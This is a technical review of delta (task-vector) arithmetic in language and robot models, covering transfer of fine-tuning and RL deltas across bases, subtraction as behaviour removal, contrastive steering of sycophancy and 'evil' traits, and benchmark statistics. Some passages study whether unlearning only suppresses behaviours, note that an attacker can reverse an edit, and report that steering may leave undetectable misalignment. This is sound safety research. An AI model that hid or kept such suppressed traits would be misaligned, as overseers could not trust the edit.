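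The large gains over the base model are also a poor measure of transferred skill, because a 70-billion-parameter model that scores 1.3% on grade-school mathematics is almost certainly failing to answer in the expected format.

Cao and colleagues also propose a formula for predicting a transplant's score:

predicted score = new base + old Instruct model − old base

The formula explained over 99% of the variation in the real scores. But when the two bases score about the same, it predicts the donor's score. Benchmarks also range from very easy to very hard, which makes it easier to explain a high percentage of the variation.

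Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, moved the 8B deltas between Llama 3.0 and 3.1 in both directions. With the Llama 3.0 delta, the Llama 3.1 base scored 29.9% on MATH, close to the donor's 28.8% and far below Llama 3.1 Instruct's 50.3%. With the Llama 3.1 delta, the Llama 3.0 base rose from 17.3% to 44.7%. The score depended mostly on the donor in both cases, and the older base's gain is good evidence that a delta can transfer the effects of post-training between these two versions.

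A transplant can also improve general chat while weakening a specialist skill. Cao and colleagues added the SFT delta of a medical Llama 3 model to the Llama 3.1 base. Instruction following rose from the donor's 52.3% to 75.4%, but accuracy on anatomy questions fell from 88.9% to 84.4%. When they instead added half of the medical delta and half of Llama 3.1's own chat delta, instruction following rose further, to 82.3%, but anatomy accuracy fell to 75.6%, close to ordinary Llama 3 Instruct's 74.8%.

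### The closest test of an RL delta on a new base

Lin and colleagues also transplanted deltas from successive stages of Tülu 3, which its developers built from Llama 3.1 by SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. Each delta runs from the Llama 3.1 base to the end of a stage, so all of them contain SFT. But two of the resulting models differ by exactly the RL delta. If φ is the Llama 3.0 recipient and B is the Llama 3.1 base,

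[φ + (θ_RLVR − B)] − [φ + (θ_DPO − B)] = θ_RLVR − θ_DPO

The same comparison works for OLMo 2 and two earlier checkpoints from its pretraining. The table shows how many points the RL stage added in each case.

| Where the RL delta was added | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, original model | +3.8 | +1.0 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Tülu 3 delta on Llama 3.0 | +4.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.3 |
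| OLMo 2, original model | +2.8 | −1.6 | +2.4 | +1.2 |
| OLMo 2 delta on a late checkpoint | +2.9 | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| OLMo 2 delta on an earlier checkpoint | −0.2 | +1.0 | +0.3 | +0.1 |

On GSM8K, the RL gain carried over in full to Llama 3.0 and the late OLMo checkpoint, but disappeared on the earlier OLMo checkpoint. OLMo's gain in instruction following didn't carry over to either checkpoint. Most of the other differences are too small to interpret without repeated runs.

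This is encouraging evidence that a pure RL delta can still work after a modest change of base. But each recipient already had the donor's SFT and DPO changes, so the RL delta was added to a model much like the one RL started from. These results don't show that the RL delta would help if added to the new base by itself.

### Distance matters even within one training run

Lin and colleagues then varied the distance between donor and recipient directly, using five checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 2 7B. M1, M2 and M3 came after 300,000, 600,000 and 929,000 steps on general text. M4 and M5 came from the middle and end of a second stage with more science and mathematics. They trained each checkpoint with SFT on the same 220,000 mathematics examples and added each resulting delta to the other four checkpoints. The table gives GSM8K accuracy. When donor and recipient are the same checkpoint,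 the figure is for ordinary SFT.

| Delta from | On M1 | On M2 | On M3 | On M4 | On M5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| M1 | 45.1 | 26.6 | 32.0 | 27.5 | 19.6 |
| M2 | 19.0 | 50.7 | 39.8 | 25.9 | 17.3 |
| M3 | 14.3 | 25.0 | 60.4 | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| M4 | 11.8 | 18.0 | 22.6 | 75.7 | 77.1 |
| M5 | 11.9 | 16.0 | 24.0 | 72.9 | 75.5 |

Moving the delta from M4 to M5 worked slightly better than training M5 directly, but moving it from M2 to M5 cut accuracy from 65.5% to 17.3%. All five checkpoints come from one continuous run and have the same shapes and tokenizer, and their hidden units had no obvious reason to change places. The transfer from M2 failed despite this shared ancestry because the weights had changed too much between M2 and M5.

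Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best when donor and recipient are linearly connected. They inferred this from the pattern of transfers and didn't measure accuracy along the lines between the checkpoints. Connectivity can't be the whole explanation, because the line between M3 and M5 is the same in both directions, yet M3's delta raised M5's score by 4.8 points while M5's delta lowered M3's by 0.4.

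The recipient's existing skill probably explains part of the difference. M5 had already learned a lot of mathematics in the second pretraining stage, so its SFT delta may mostly have helped it use what it knew. M3 lacked that knowledge. An RL delta could fail for the same reason, since RL reinforces answers the donor can already produce sometimes. That would fit the vanishing GSM8K gain on M3, the earlier OLMo checkpoint.

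Further SFT reversed the damage, raising M5 with M1's delta from 19.6% to 78.6%, above the 75.5% M5 reached when trained without the delta. A model that scores poorly after a delta is added can therefore still be a good starting point for more training.

### Models that diverged after pretraining

Horoi, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs*, tested whether aligning the models' parameters helps when two teams have post-trained the same base separately. They subtracted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from Nemotron-Nano, a reasoning model that Nvidia built on it, and added the difference to Tülu 3. The model they subtracted is the one Nvidia started from, as in Ji and colleagues' RL transfers to vision-language models. But they don't report how much of Nvidia's training was SFT and how much was RL.

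Before adding the delta, Horoi and colleagues aligned Tülu 3 to Llama-3.1-Instruct in three steps:

1. Reorder the hidden units in each feed-forward layer to match.
2. Rotate the attention weights, using one rotation for each key head and all the query heads that share it, and a similar one for the value and output weights.
3. Rescale the queries by α and the keys by 1/α.

One version chose these changes by comparing the models' weights, and another by comparing their internal activations on sample prompts.

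| Model | Mean of six reasoning tests | AIME 2024 | IFEval | MMLU-Pro | BigBenchHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 20.7 | 4.6 | 83.5 | 28.3 | 48.0 |
| Tülu 3 + delta, no alignment | 62.8 | 55.9 | 59.7 | 29.2 | 41.3 |
| Tülu 3 + delta, aligned by weights | 64.0 | 61.2 | 60.1 | 29.2 | 41.3 |
| Tülu 3 + delta, aligned by activations | 63.2 | 56.7 | 80.1 | 12.5 | 35.0 |
| Nemotron-Nano | 68.5 | 58.4 | 79.0 | 31.9 | 46.0 |

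The means in this table are averages of the six scores listed in the paper. The paper instead reports averages of 29.3% for Tülu 3, 63.3% for the merged model without alignment, and 64.4% and 63.8% for the merged models with alignment. All four would match the listed scores if they also included a seventh, unlisted test on which Tülu 3 scored about 81% and the merged models about 67%.

By either calculation, plain addition produced nearly all the improvement, and alignment added about one point or less. The extra gain from aligning by weights came entirely from AIME and AMC, two small competition tests. Aligning by weights slightly lowered the scores on the other four tests combined.

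Matching hidden units by their weights always left every unit in its original place, as we would expect for two models descended from the same base. Alignment therefore did not help here by correcting swapped units. In a separate test, most of the small gain came from rotations.

The delta also damaged Tülu 3's instruction following. Its IFEval score fell from 83.5% to 59.7%, far below the donor's 79.0%, so the recipient didn't simply acquire the donor's behavior. Aligning by activations kept IFEval at 80.1%, but accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten choices per question, fell to 12.5%, close to random guessing.

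Alignment itself may have caused some of that loss. Llama models already rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on each token's position. An extra rotation generally changes the attention scores unless the method restricts it to fit this scheme, and the paper doesn't mention such a restriction. Testing the aligned Tülu 3 before adding the delta would help check this, because its scores should match the original model's if alignment preserves the function.

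### Separately pretrained bases

Alignment should matter much more when the donor and recipient were pretrained separately. Researchers have tried several ways to carry a delta across without retraining. Rinaldi and colleagues reorder heads and units using only the weights. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) uses the recipient's gradients to decide which parts of the delta to keep, without any reordering.

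Other methods handle models of different sizes. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) moves deltas between CLIP models of different widths trained on different image datasets, and reports gains even on recipient models that were already strong. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) estimates the match between models from a small set of examples and also handles models with different numbers of layers.

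These experiments use supervised deltas, mostly on image classification and short text tasks. Those tasks don't test whether a model can still reason correctly over thousands of tokens. None of the four methods has been tested on an RL delta, so there is no direct evidence that an RL delta would still work on a separately pretrained language model.

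## Does subtracting a delta remove a behaviour or only suppress it?

Available evidence suggests that subtracting a delta more often suppresses a behaviour than removes it. RL often makes a model do more of something it could already do, which is another reason to expect suppression. But most experiments on subtraction used deltas from supervised training, so they are only indirect evidence about RL.

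### Three models to subtract from

Subtracting an RL delta τ can show different things depending on the starting model. θ₀ is the checkpoint before RL, and θ₁ is the model after it.

Subtracting τ from the RL-trained model itself, at scale 1, gives

θ₁ − τ = θ₀

Subtracting the RL delta at a scale of 1 only restores the pre-RL checkpoint, θ₀, which anyone who has it could load instead. The restored model can do whatever θ₀ could do, including the unwanted behaviour if θ₀ sometimes produced it. Subtracting the delta at a scale above 1 moves the weights past θ₀, so it does test the arithmetic.

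Developers often discover a problem only after they have trained the model further. If σ is the delta from that later training, subtracting τ gives

(θ₁ + σ) − τ = θ₀ + σ

Subtracting the RL delta τ from a model that was trained further after RL leaves the base model plus σ, the delta from the later training. Nobody has trained this model. σ was learned with the RL changes in place, but is now applied without them. σ may also contain the behaviour. If the later stage fine-tuned the model on answers that the RL model wrote, it taught the behaviour a second time, and subtracting τ leaves that second copy in place. This experiment can show whether the behaviour still depends on the RL changes.

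Subtracting τ from a model that never went through the RL run that produced τ cannot remove anything that run taught. If the model gets worse at a skill, the direction matters for that skill. The original task-arithmetic experiments subtracted deltas from the pretrained model, which had not had the training that produced them. The test of the GSM8K reasoning vector likewise subtracted it from a model that had gone through a different RL run.

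### What the model could do before RL

The usual measure of what a model can do at all is pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure to compare models before and after RLVR. Subtracting the RL delta at scale 1 from the trained models would return exactly the models from before RL.

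The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32B base model led its RL-trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In one training run, pass@1 (the success rate with one attempt) on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the RL-trained model solved.

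With hundreds of attempts, a model can reach the right number by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The pattern was the same for code, where a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) offers a smaller and more direct example. It selected 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before RL, when it always chose the most likely next token, but got right after RL. The pre-RL model then made up to 64 attempts at each problem using random sampling.

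| Attempts per problem | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved before RL | 23.5% | 60% | 91% | 100% |

Subtracting the RL delta would therefore cut the model's score on these problems from 29 to 0 as measured by the original test, but the model could still solve all 29.

In contrast, Yue and colleagues found that the distilled model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a pass@k well above its base model's at every k they tested. By this measure, undoing a distillation delta removes abilities, whereas undoing a typical RLVR delta only makes the model less reliable.

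### A rare behaviour can still be a problem

A model that does something dangerous once in 1,000 answers may not be safe to release, even though a mathematics model that succeeds that rarely is useless for most purposes. Suppose RL raised an unwanted behaviour from 0.1% of answers to 60%, and subtraction returned it to 0.1%. A test of 100 answers would miss the behaviour 90% of the time (0.999^100), while a test of 5,000 would include at least one case 99% of the time.

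A larger scale can make the behaviour rarer still without touching the ability behind it. Suppose the model chooses between the behaviour and an ordinary answer, and the behaviour's score minus the other's is −5 before RL and +1 after. If the score follows the scale exactly, subtraction has these effects:

| Scale subtracted from the RL model | Score difference | Probability of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
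| 0 | +1 | 73% |
| 1 | −5 | 0.67% |
| 2 | −11 | 0.0017% |

In this example, only the choice changes. The weights that carry out the behaviour are the same in every row, so a prompt or further training that raises the score would bring the behaviour back.

### Can RL add something new?

Standard RLVR has trouble teaching a model something it never does, because a GRPO group in which every answer fails provides no learning signal. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, only about 6% of groups of 64 answers contain a success. In *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) similarly derive that the expected change in a token's score is proportional to the probability the model already gives it. They argue that early training therefore narrows what a model can solve, but that longer training can raise the probability of rare, better choices once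 the common ones stop improving.

Several replies to Yue and colleagues report larger effects from RL. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a 1.7B model produced the target behaviour about 0.5% of the time before training. Rewarding only complete success failed, but rewarding partial progress raised the rate to nearly 50%. Even at the original 0.5% rate, though, the model would have had a 72% chance of producing the behaviour at least once in 256 attempts, so subtracting the delta would make the behaviour rare again but would not eliminate it.

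In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) did raise pass@256, by an average of 9.8 points across five models. But before each of three rounds of RL, they fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near or beyond the limit of what it could solve. Ordinary RLVR on the same models lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points. The delta from their full method therefore mixes SFT and RL, and the new abilities may depend on the SFT.

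The best candidates for abilities created by RL alone come from long training runs and from tasks that combine simpler skills. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites two such studies that report behaviours the base model didn't show even with extensive sampling. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that RL could teach a model to combine skills if SFT had first taught it the separate skills.

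Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that the answer depends on what the model can do before RL. If it can already produce whole solutions, RL mainly makes them more frequent, and undoing the RL leaves the ability. If it can carry out the steps but not combine them, undoing the RL should remove the ability to combine them but leave the steps, which would probably make the skill easy to relearn. If it lacks the steps, RL has little to reinforce, so its delta is unlikely to contain the skill.

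### An audit of subtraction in robot policies

The most detailed test of subtraction used robot-control models whose deltas came from imitating demonstrations, not from RL. In *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) started with a model of about 1.4 billion weights that could perform ten simulated tabletop tasks. For each task, they also trained a separate expert from an earlier checkpoint, then subtracted the checkpoint's weights from the expert's to get that task's delta. They subtracted one delta at a time from the ten-task model and had the robot attempt every task 20 times after each subtraction.

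The ten-task model had learned each skill in its own training run, not from the subtracted delta. The experiment therefore resembles subtracting an RL delta from a model that has the behaviour but never went through that RL stage.

At scale 1, the ten subtractions had three kinds of outcome.

| Outcome | Skills subtracted | Success on that skill | Other nine skills, as a share of normal success |
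|---|---|---|---|
| Separated | Open middle drawer; wine on cabinet; bowl in top drawer; push plate; cream cheese in bowl | 0–15% | 44–65% |
| Resistant | Bowl on stove; bowl on cabinet; turn on stove | 30–100% | 10–44% |
| Collapsed | Bowl on plate; wine on rack | 0% | 0% |

Subtracting the delta for turning on the stove, one of the three resistant skills, left that skill at 100% but cut the other nine to 37% of their normal success. The paper says in one place that subtracting the resistant skills' deltas left success on the other skills high, but its figures show that this did more damage on average than subtracting the deltas for the five separated skills.

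For the five separated skills, Wang and colleagues then chose a scale for each and tested again from new starting positions.

| Skill subtracted | Scale | Success on that skill | Other nine, share of normal success | Worst of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open middle drawer | 0.75 | 0% | 78% | 35% |
| Wine on cabinet | 1 | 0% | 65% | 0% |
| Bowl in top drawer | 1 | 0% | 48% | 0% |
| Push plate | 1 | 0% | 65% | 0% |
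| Cream cheese in bowl | 1.25 | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Mean | | 0% | 52% | |

A test of the target task alone would count all five as complete successes. The margin between removing one task and losing the rest can be narrow. With the cream cheese task as the target, the robot at scale 1 still succeeded at it 15% of the time and kept 64% of its normal success on the other tasks. Raising the scale to 1.25 eliminated the remaining 15%, but also almost all success on the other tasks.

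Zero successes in 20 attempts also doesn't rule out some remaining drawer skill, because the 95% confidence interval for the success rate extends to 16%. The effect does depend on the delta's direction, since a random weight change of the same length left the success rate at 75%. Three rewordings of the drawer instruction also failed to bring the skill back, so the subtraction did more than break the skill's link to one phrase.

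### The result depends on how the delta was made

Wang and colleagues trained the drawer expert three times, changing only the order of the data. Subtracting each run's delta at scale 1 left the skill at 0%, 70% and 5%. The result also depended on the LoRA adapter's rank. A rank-64 delta suppressed the skill completely, while a rank-16 delta left it at 95%, even though the stored rank-16 adapter had a larger norm.

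In *NegMerge*, Kim, Han and Choe (2025) found a milder version of this problem in image classifiers, again without RL. Accuracy on the data the model should forget varied by up to 15 points with the fine-tuning settings. To fix this, they make 10 to 30 deltas with different settings, keep only the 5% to 10% of entries that have the same sign in all of them, and subtract the average. This won't work on a single released RL model, because it requires many training runs on the same behaviour.

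Comparing the deltas in advance didn't show which skills subtraction would damage. The robot deltas were nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine of 0.011, yet subtracting one still damaged the other skills. Wang and colleagues also measured how far a small step along each delta moved the model's internal activations on its own task, compared with the other tasks. This measure ranked the ten skills fairly well by how easily subtraction suppressed them. On a second set of tasks, however, the only skill they fully suppressed scored lowest on this measure.

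Subtraction generally worked less well on those other sets of tasks. When the tasks shared the same basic movements or had several steps, no subtraction suppressed its target while leaving the other skills mostly intact. On the original kind of task, some subtractions did achieve this in two other robot models with different designs, so the limit seems to come more from the tasks than from one architecture.

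### Subtracting several deltas at once

When Wang and colleagues subtracted the deltas for two of the separated skills at a scale of 0.71, success on the remaining skills fell to 10%. When they subtracted three or more, the robot failed at everything, even though they lowered the scale each time to keep the total change about the same length. Subtracting the deltas one after the other at scale 1 was no better, and neither was making them orthogonal first. The assumption that each delta affects only its own inputs clearly fails here.

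They also compared subtraction with methods that retrain the model to forget. Gradient ascent trains the model to do worse on demonstrations of the target skill. NegGrad+ and Gradient-Difference do the same but also train it on the skills it should keep. The table shows success rates with the drawer skill as the target.

| Method | Drawer skill | Mean of the other nine | Worst of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
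| No change | 100% | 93.3% | 85% |
| Subtraction | 0% | 73.9% | 35% |
| Gradient ascent | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| NegGrad+ | 0% | 66.1% | 0% |
| Gradient-Difference | 0% | 88.3% | 35% |
| Retraining without the drawer skill | 0% | 95.6% | 85% |

Subtraction seems to work reasonably well on the drawer skill, but that was its best case among the five skills. The edit itself takes under a second and needs no data, though it first requires an expert trained on the behaviour that someone wants to remove.

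### How quickly does the skill come back?

A relearning test checks more directly whether subtraction removed the skill. If it did, retraining the model should take about as long as teaching the skill to a comparable model that never had it. If the skill comes back much faster, subtraction probably left some of what supports it in place.

Wang and colleagues retrained the model on the drawer skill after subtracting it, and compared it with the initial checkpoint.

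| Fine-tuning steps | 0 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-task model after subtraction | 0% | 85% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Initial checkpoint, never taught the skill | 0% | 0% | 100% | 95% | 80% |
| Ten-task model before subtraction | 100% | 100% | 85% | 100% | 95% |

After 250 steps, the model with the delta subtracted had largely regained the skill, while the initial checkpoint still failed every time. This result is consistent with masking rather than deletion, but it comes from only one skill and one training run.

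The comparison is weaker than the 250-step column suggests. The initial checkpoint had caught up by 500 steps. It also seems to have lacked the other nine skills. The ten-task model had already learned the scene and how to move the arm, and either could help it learn to open a drawer even if subtraction had erased that skill completely. The model retrained without the drawer skill, which Wang and colleagues had already built for the comparison of methods, would have been a much better control. They don't report how quickly it learned the skill.

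The subtraction can also be reversed easily, without training, by adding the delta back. In 32-bit arithmetic this restored every weight exactly, while in bfloat16 about 8.5% of the weights ended up slightly different. An attacker who has the delta could therefore undo the edit. Reversibility isn't evidence that the skill survived inside the edited model, though, because adding the delta back would restore the skill even if the subtraction had removed it completely.

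In language models, too, a little further training can bring back abilities that unlearning seemed to have removed, according to studies that Wang and colleagues cite, including Deeb and Roger (2024). Those studies concern unlearning methods in general, not the subtraction of RL deltas.

Whether an RL-trained behaviour looks removed or only suppressed after subtraction could depend on how the model is retrained. RL can reinforce a behaviour only when the model produces it. If the behaviour appears in 2% of answers, 73% of GRPO groups of 64 contain at least one example, but at 0.02% only 1.3% do. A subtraction that merely made the behaviour rarer would therefore slow relearning by RL and could look like removal. SFT on written examples doesn't depend on the model producing the behaviour, so it is a stricter test of removal.

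### Contrastive weight steering

A delta from ordinary fine-tuning contains more than the behaviour of interest, such as the format and topic of the training examples. Fierro and Roger (2025) try to cancel this extra content by fine-tuning the same model twice, once on answers that show a behaviour and once on answers that show its opposite. If c stands for the changes common to both runs, and p and n for the changes specific to each, the difference is

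(θ₀ + c + p) − (θ₀ + c + n) = p − n

Contrastive weight steering uses the difference in weights between two SFT runs. It was compared with activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations while it runs. The comparison first looked at sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user regardless of the facts. Weight steering worked better on test questions unlike the training examples, especially at changing what the model said and not just its tone. The results were similar for a model that had learned to trust users' suggested answers to arithmetic problems and then faced users who were always wrong.

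In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) separately tested the method as a baseline for their own. They instructed each model to show a trait, subtracted a delta for that trait, and had another model score the answers. Lower scores mean less of the trait. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning deltas with contrastive ones, and its last three columns give accuracy on GSM8K as a control task. None of these deltas came from RL.

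| Model and trait | Trait score before | Ordinary delta | Contrastive delta | GSM8K before | Ordinary delta | Contrastive delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, sycophancy | 92.1 | 32.3 | 24.9 | 77.1 | 76.7 | 77.6 |
| Llama 3.1, hallucination | 97.5 | 26.0 | 3.3 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.1, "evil" | 95.4 | 8.6 | 1.6 | 77.1 | 75.9 | 77.2 |
| Qwen2.5, sycophancy | 64.7 | 10.5 | 5.8 | 78.5 | 79.8 | 80.4 |
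| Qwen2.5, hallucination | 79.9 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 78.5 | 76.7 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5, "evil" | 69.9 | 24.5 | 0.0 | 78.5 | 79.7 | 15.7 |

The contrastive deltas suppressed every trait more strongly, and for sycophancy they did so without lowering the GSM8K score. But two of the six, the Llama hallucination edit and the Qwen "evil" edit, ruined the model's ability to do grade-school mathematics. The damage hardly showed on MMLU, which needs only short answers. Scores there fell from 68.3% to 64.2% for the Llama edit and from 71.8% to 70.9% for the Qwen edit.

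Some of this damage may come from how Perin and colleagues set the scale. They chose the scale that increased each trait most while the answers stayed coherent, then flipped its sign. Adding and subtracting a delta can have unequal effects, so a scale that is safe for adding may be too large for subtracting.

Combining subtractions caused problems here too. Subtracting any one of the three ordinary deltas left Llama's GSM8K accuracy above 75%, but subtracting all three cut it to 32.9%. The hallucination score also rose from 26.0 to 44.7, so subtracting two more deltas undid part of the first subtraction's effect.

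Fierro and Roger warn that their method may steer a model away only from misalignment that people can detect, and leave subtler kinds in place. The method needs examples of the bad behaviour and its opposite, which nobody can produce for a behaviour they can't recognise. A low score on a sycophancy test is therefore weak evidence about anything outside that test. Neither group's results include a relearning test, so they don't show whether the traits were removed or only suppressed.

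### Pure RL deltas are almost untested

No published study seems to have subtracted a pure RL delta from a model that was trained further after RL, or to have measured how quickly an RL-trained behaviour returns once the delta is subtracted. Subtracting the GSM8K reasoning vector doesn't provide this evidence, because that vector may include a reversed SFT delta and the test measured only accuracy.

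The difference between Zheng and colleagues' two RL-trained programming models comes closer, since it is in effect a contrastive delta made entirely by RL. But subtracting part of it only replaced one kind of failure with another, and Zheng and colleagues weren't trying to remove a behaviour.

RL deltas are usually shorter than supervised ones, so subtracting them could damage other skills less than it did in the robot models. But a short delta may need a large scale to push a behaviour below its pre-RL rate, and RL deltas break models at large scales. The comparisons before and after RL settle only the simplest case, in which subtraction returns the old checkpoint with its old abilities. If developers have since trained the model on answers it produced after RL, it is unknown how much of the behaviour would survive subtraction.

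## How can a real transfer be told from an apparent one?

A higher score after adding a delta is good evidence of a transfer only after tests rule out simpler explanations. The usual ones are a badly measured baseline, chance, a change in answer format, and a scaling factor for the delta that happened to suit the test questions. The table lists seven tests in a sensible order to run them.

| Test | Mistaken conclusion it rules out |
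|---|---|
| 1. Reproduce the published scores of the unedited models | The delta improved reasoning, when the test setup had understated the baseline |
| 2. Compare with the base as well as the parents | The merge kept most of a skill, when it scores below the model its parents started from |
| 3. Add random deltas of equal size | This direction matters, when any change of that size would do the same |
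| 4. Choose the scale on separate questions | The delta works at this scale, when the scale only suited the test questions |
| 5. Count unreadable answers apart from wrong ones | The model gained or lost a skill, when only its answer format changed |
| 6. Test control tasks | The edit affected only its target |
| 7. Retrain briefly after a subtraction | The behaviour is gone, when the model relearns it almost at once |

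### Start with the unedited models

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on RL for language models. Most of them reported pre-RL scores far below Qwen's official figures or other standardised results. In quite a few cases, the RL-trained model scored lower than its starting model does when the starting model is tested properly. Their LessWrong post lists fixes that don't change the weights: using the correct prompt format, extracting answers better, sampling at the recommended temperature, and including worked examples in the prompt. These papers trained models rather than adding deltas, but an understated baseline inflates the apparent gain from either method.

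Scores can also change even if the model is unchanged. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that they shift with decoding settings, random seeds, prompt format and even hardware. Zbeeb and colleagues give the unmodified 1.5B model's GSM8K score as 45.1% in one table and 45.7% in another. The merged model with the prefix scores 50.0% in the first and 49.4% in the second. Each model's score differs by only about eight questions between the tables, but together these differences shrink the gain from 4.9 points to 3.7.

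The choice of comparison can hide a loss altogether. One common measure divides the merged model's score by the specialist's. Marczak, Magistri and colleagues (2025), in *No Task Left Behind*, instead measure the share of the specialist's gain that survives:

share kept = (merged − base) / (specialist − base)

When Wu and colleagues averaged MATH-RL with Oat-Zero, the merged model scored 82.4% on GSM8K, compared with 89.1% for the parents' average and 86.0% for the base. The merged model's score was 92% of the parents' average, but its change from the base was −116% of the parents' average gain.

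### How large does a gain have to be?

A benchmark is a sample of the questions its authors could have asked. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 45% on GSM8K's 1,319 questions has a standard error of 1.4 points. If we treat two models' scores as independent, the standard error of their difference is √2 times as large, or about 1.9 points, so a gain must reach about 3.8 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. Adding the GSM8K reasoning vector without the prefix raised the score by 2.6 points at 1.5B and 3.6 points at 7B, so neither gain is significant by this test.

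HumanEval is much smaller, with 164 problems. At a score of 55%, the standard error is 3.9 points for a single score and 5.5 points for the difference between two independent scores. The vector's 2.2-point gain on HumanEval amounts to fewer than four problems.

This calculation is too pessimistic when both models answer the same questions, because hard questions tend to be hard for both. A paired test removes that shared variation by looking only at the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose an original model solves 43 of 100 problems and an edited one solves 52. The number of problems that only one of them solves can vary widely without changing either score.

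| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Both models correct | 40 | 20 |
| Only the edited model correct | 12 | 32 |
| Only the original correct | 3 | 23 |
| Neither correct | 45 | 25 |

McNemar's test calculates the probability that a fair coin would split the disagreements at least this unevenly in either direction. That probability is 3.5% for the 12–3 split in case A and about 28% for the 32–23 split in case B. An unpaired test gives about 20% for both, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

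The test can still miss real effects when the two models disagree on few tasks. McClendon compared joint RL with the RAM+ merge on AppWorld and found 27 tasks that only one of the two models solved. The difference would have been significant only if one model had solved at least 20 of them, a lead of 13 tasks, or nearly 8 points.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of error. One is the choice of questions, and the other is the randomness of the model's answers to a given question. Pairing mainly reduces the first, and averaging several answers per question reduces the second. For typical model pairs at about 50% on HumanEval, Wang gives these figures:

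| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer each | 6 points | 11 points |
| Paired, one answer each | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Wang also finds that the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of one model's score. If so on GSM8K, the 2.6-point gain would be 1.9 standard errors, just short of significance. Zbeeb and colleagues could settle whether the gain is significant from their existing outputs, by counting the questions on which the two models disagree.

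Sampling more answers per problem doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from having few problems. A model that attempts each of AIME's 30 problems 64 times produces 1,920 answers, but if it always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, the standard error is still about 9 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for such clustered data and recommends reporting differences question by question.

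### Random deltas and the choice of scale

A random delta should have the same norm as the real one in every weight matrix, since some layers tolerate change better than others. Ideally, it should also have the same singular values, so that it is concentrated in as few directions as the real one. McClendon built random adapters this way to check a cosine measurement, and the same method would work here.

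Comparing the real delta with one random delta is not enough. A real delta no better than a random draw would still beat all of 19 random deltas about one time in 20. Ji and colleagues' gains passed a test of this kind. But a random delta is easy to beat, because in a model with billions of weights it overlaps very little with the few directions that matter to a task. A delta from SFT on the same questions, scaled to the same length as the real one, is a harder and more informative comparison.

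The scale needs to be chosen on a separate set of questions, because picking the best of several noisy scores favours lucky ones. Suppose four scales are equally good, and their GSM8K scores have independent errors of 1.4 points. On average, the highest score will be about 1.4 points too high. With ten scales on HumanEval, the bias reaches 6 points. Testing every scale on the same questions makes the errors correlated, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

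Zbeeb and colleagues compared scales on GSM8K itself, so their preference for a scale of 1 could be partly due to luck. Marczak and colleagues chose their scale on held-out validation data.

### Unreadable answers and control tasks

A model's score is the share of its answers that the software can read, multiplied by its accuracy on those answers. If 60% are readable and 75% of these are correct, the score is 45%. Raising the readable share to 70% lifts the score to 52.5% with no change in accuracy on readable answers.

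In *Thinking at the Right Size*, Zhou, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) found a case where grading made a transfer look worse than it was. They removed about half the layers of a base model and trained this smaller student by distillation from the original. They then added the weight changes from this training to students cut from the chat and reasoning versions of the same base. Some of the resulting reasoning models lost points on IFEval because they wrote malformed markers around their reasoning, and the software grades only the text after the closing marker. These models remained strong on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of part of MMLU, where grading doesn't depend on the markers.

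Accuracy measured only on readable answers can also mislead, because a model may fail to finish mainly on the hardest problems, and leaving those out inflates its score. It is safer to grade every answer twice, once strictly and once leniently, and read a sample of the answers where the two grades differ. Reporting cut-off answers separately also shows whether a longer token limit would recover them.

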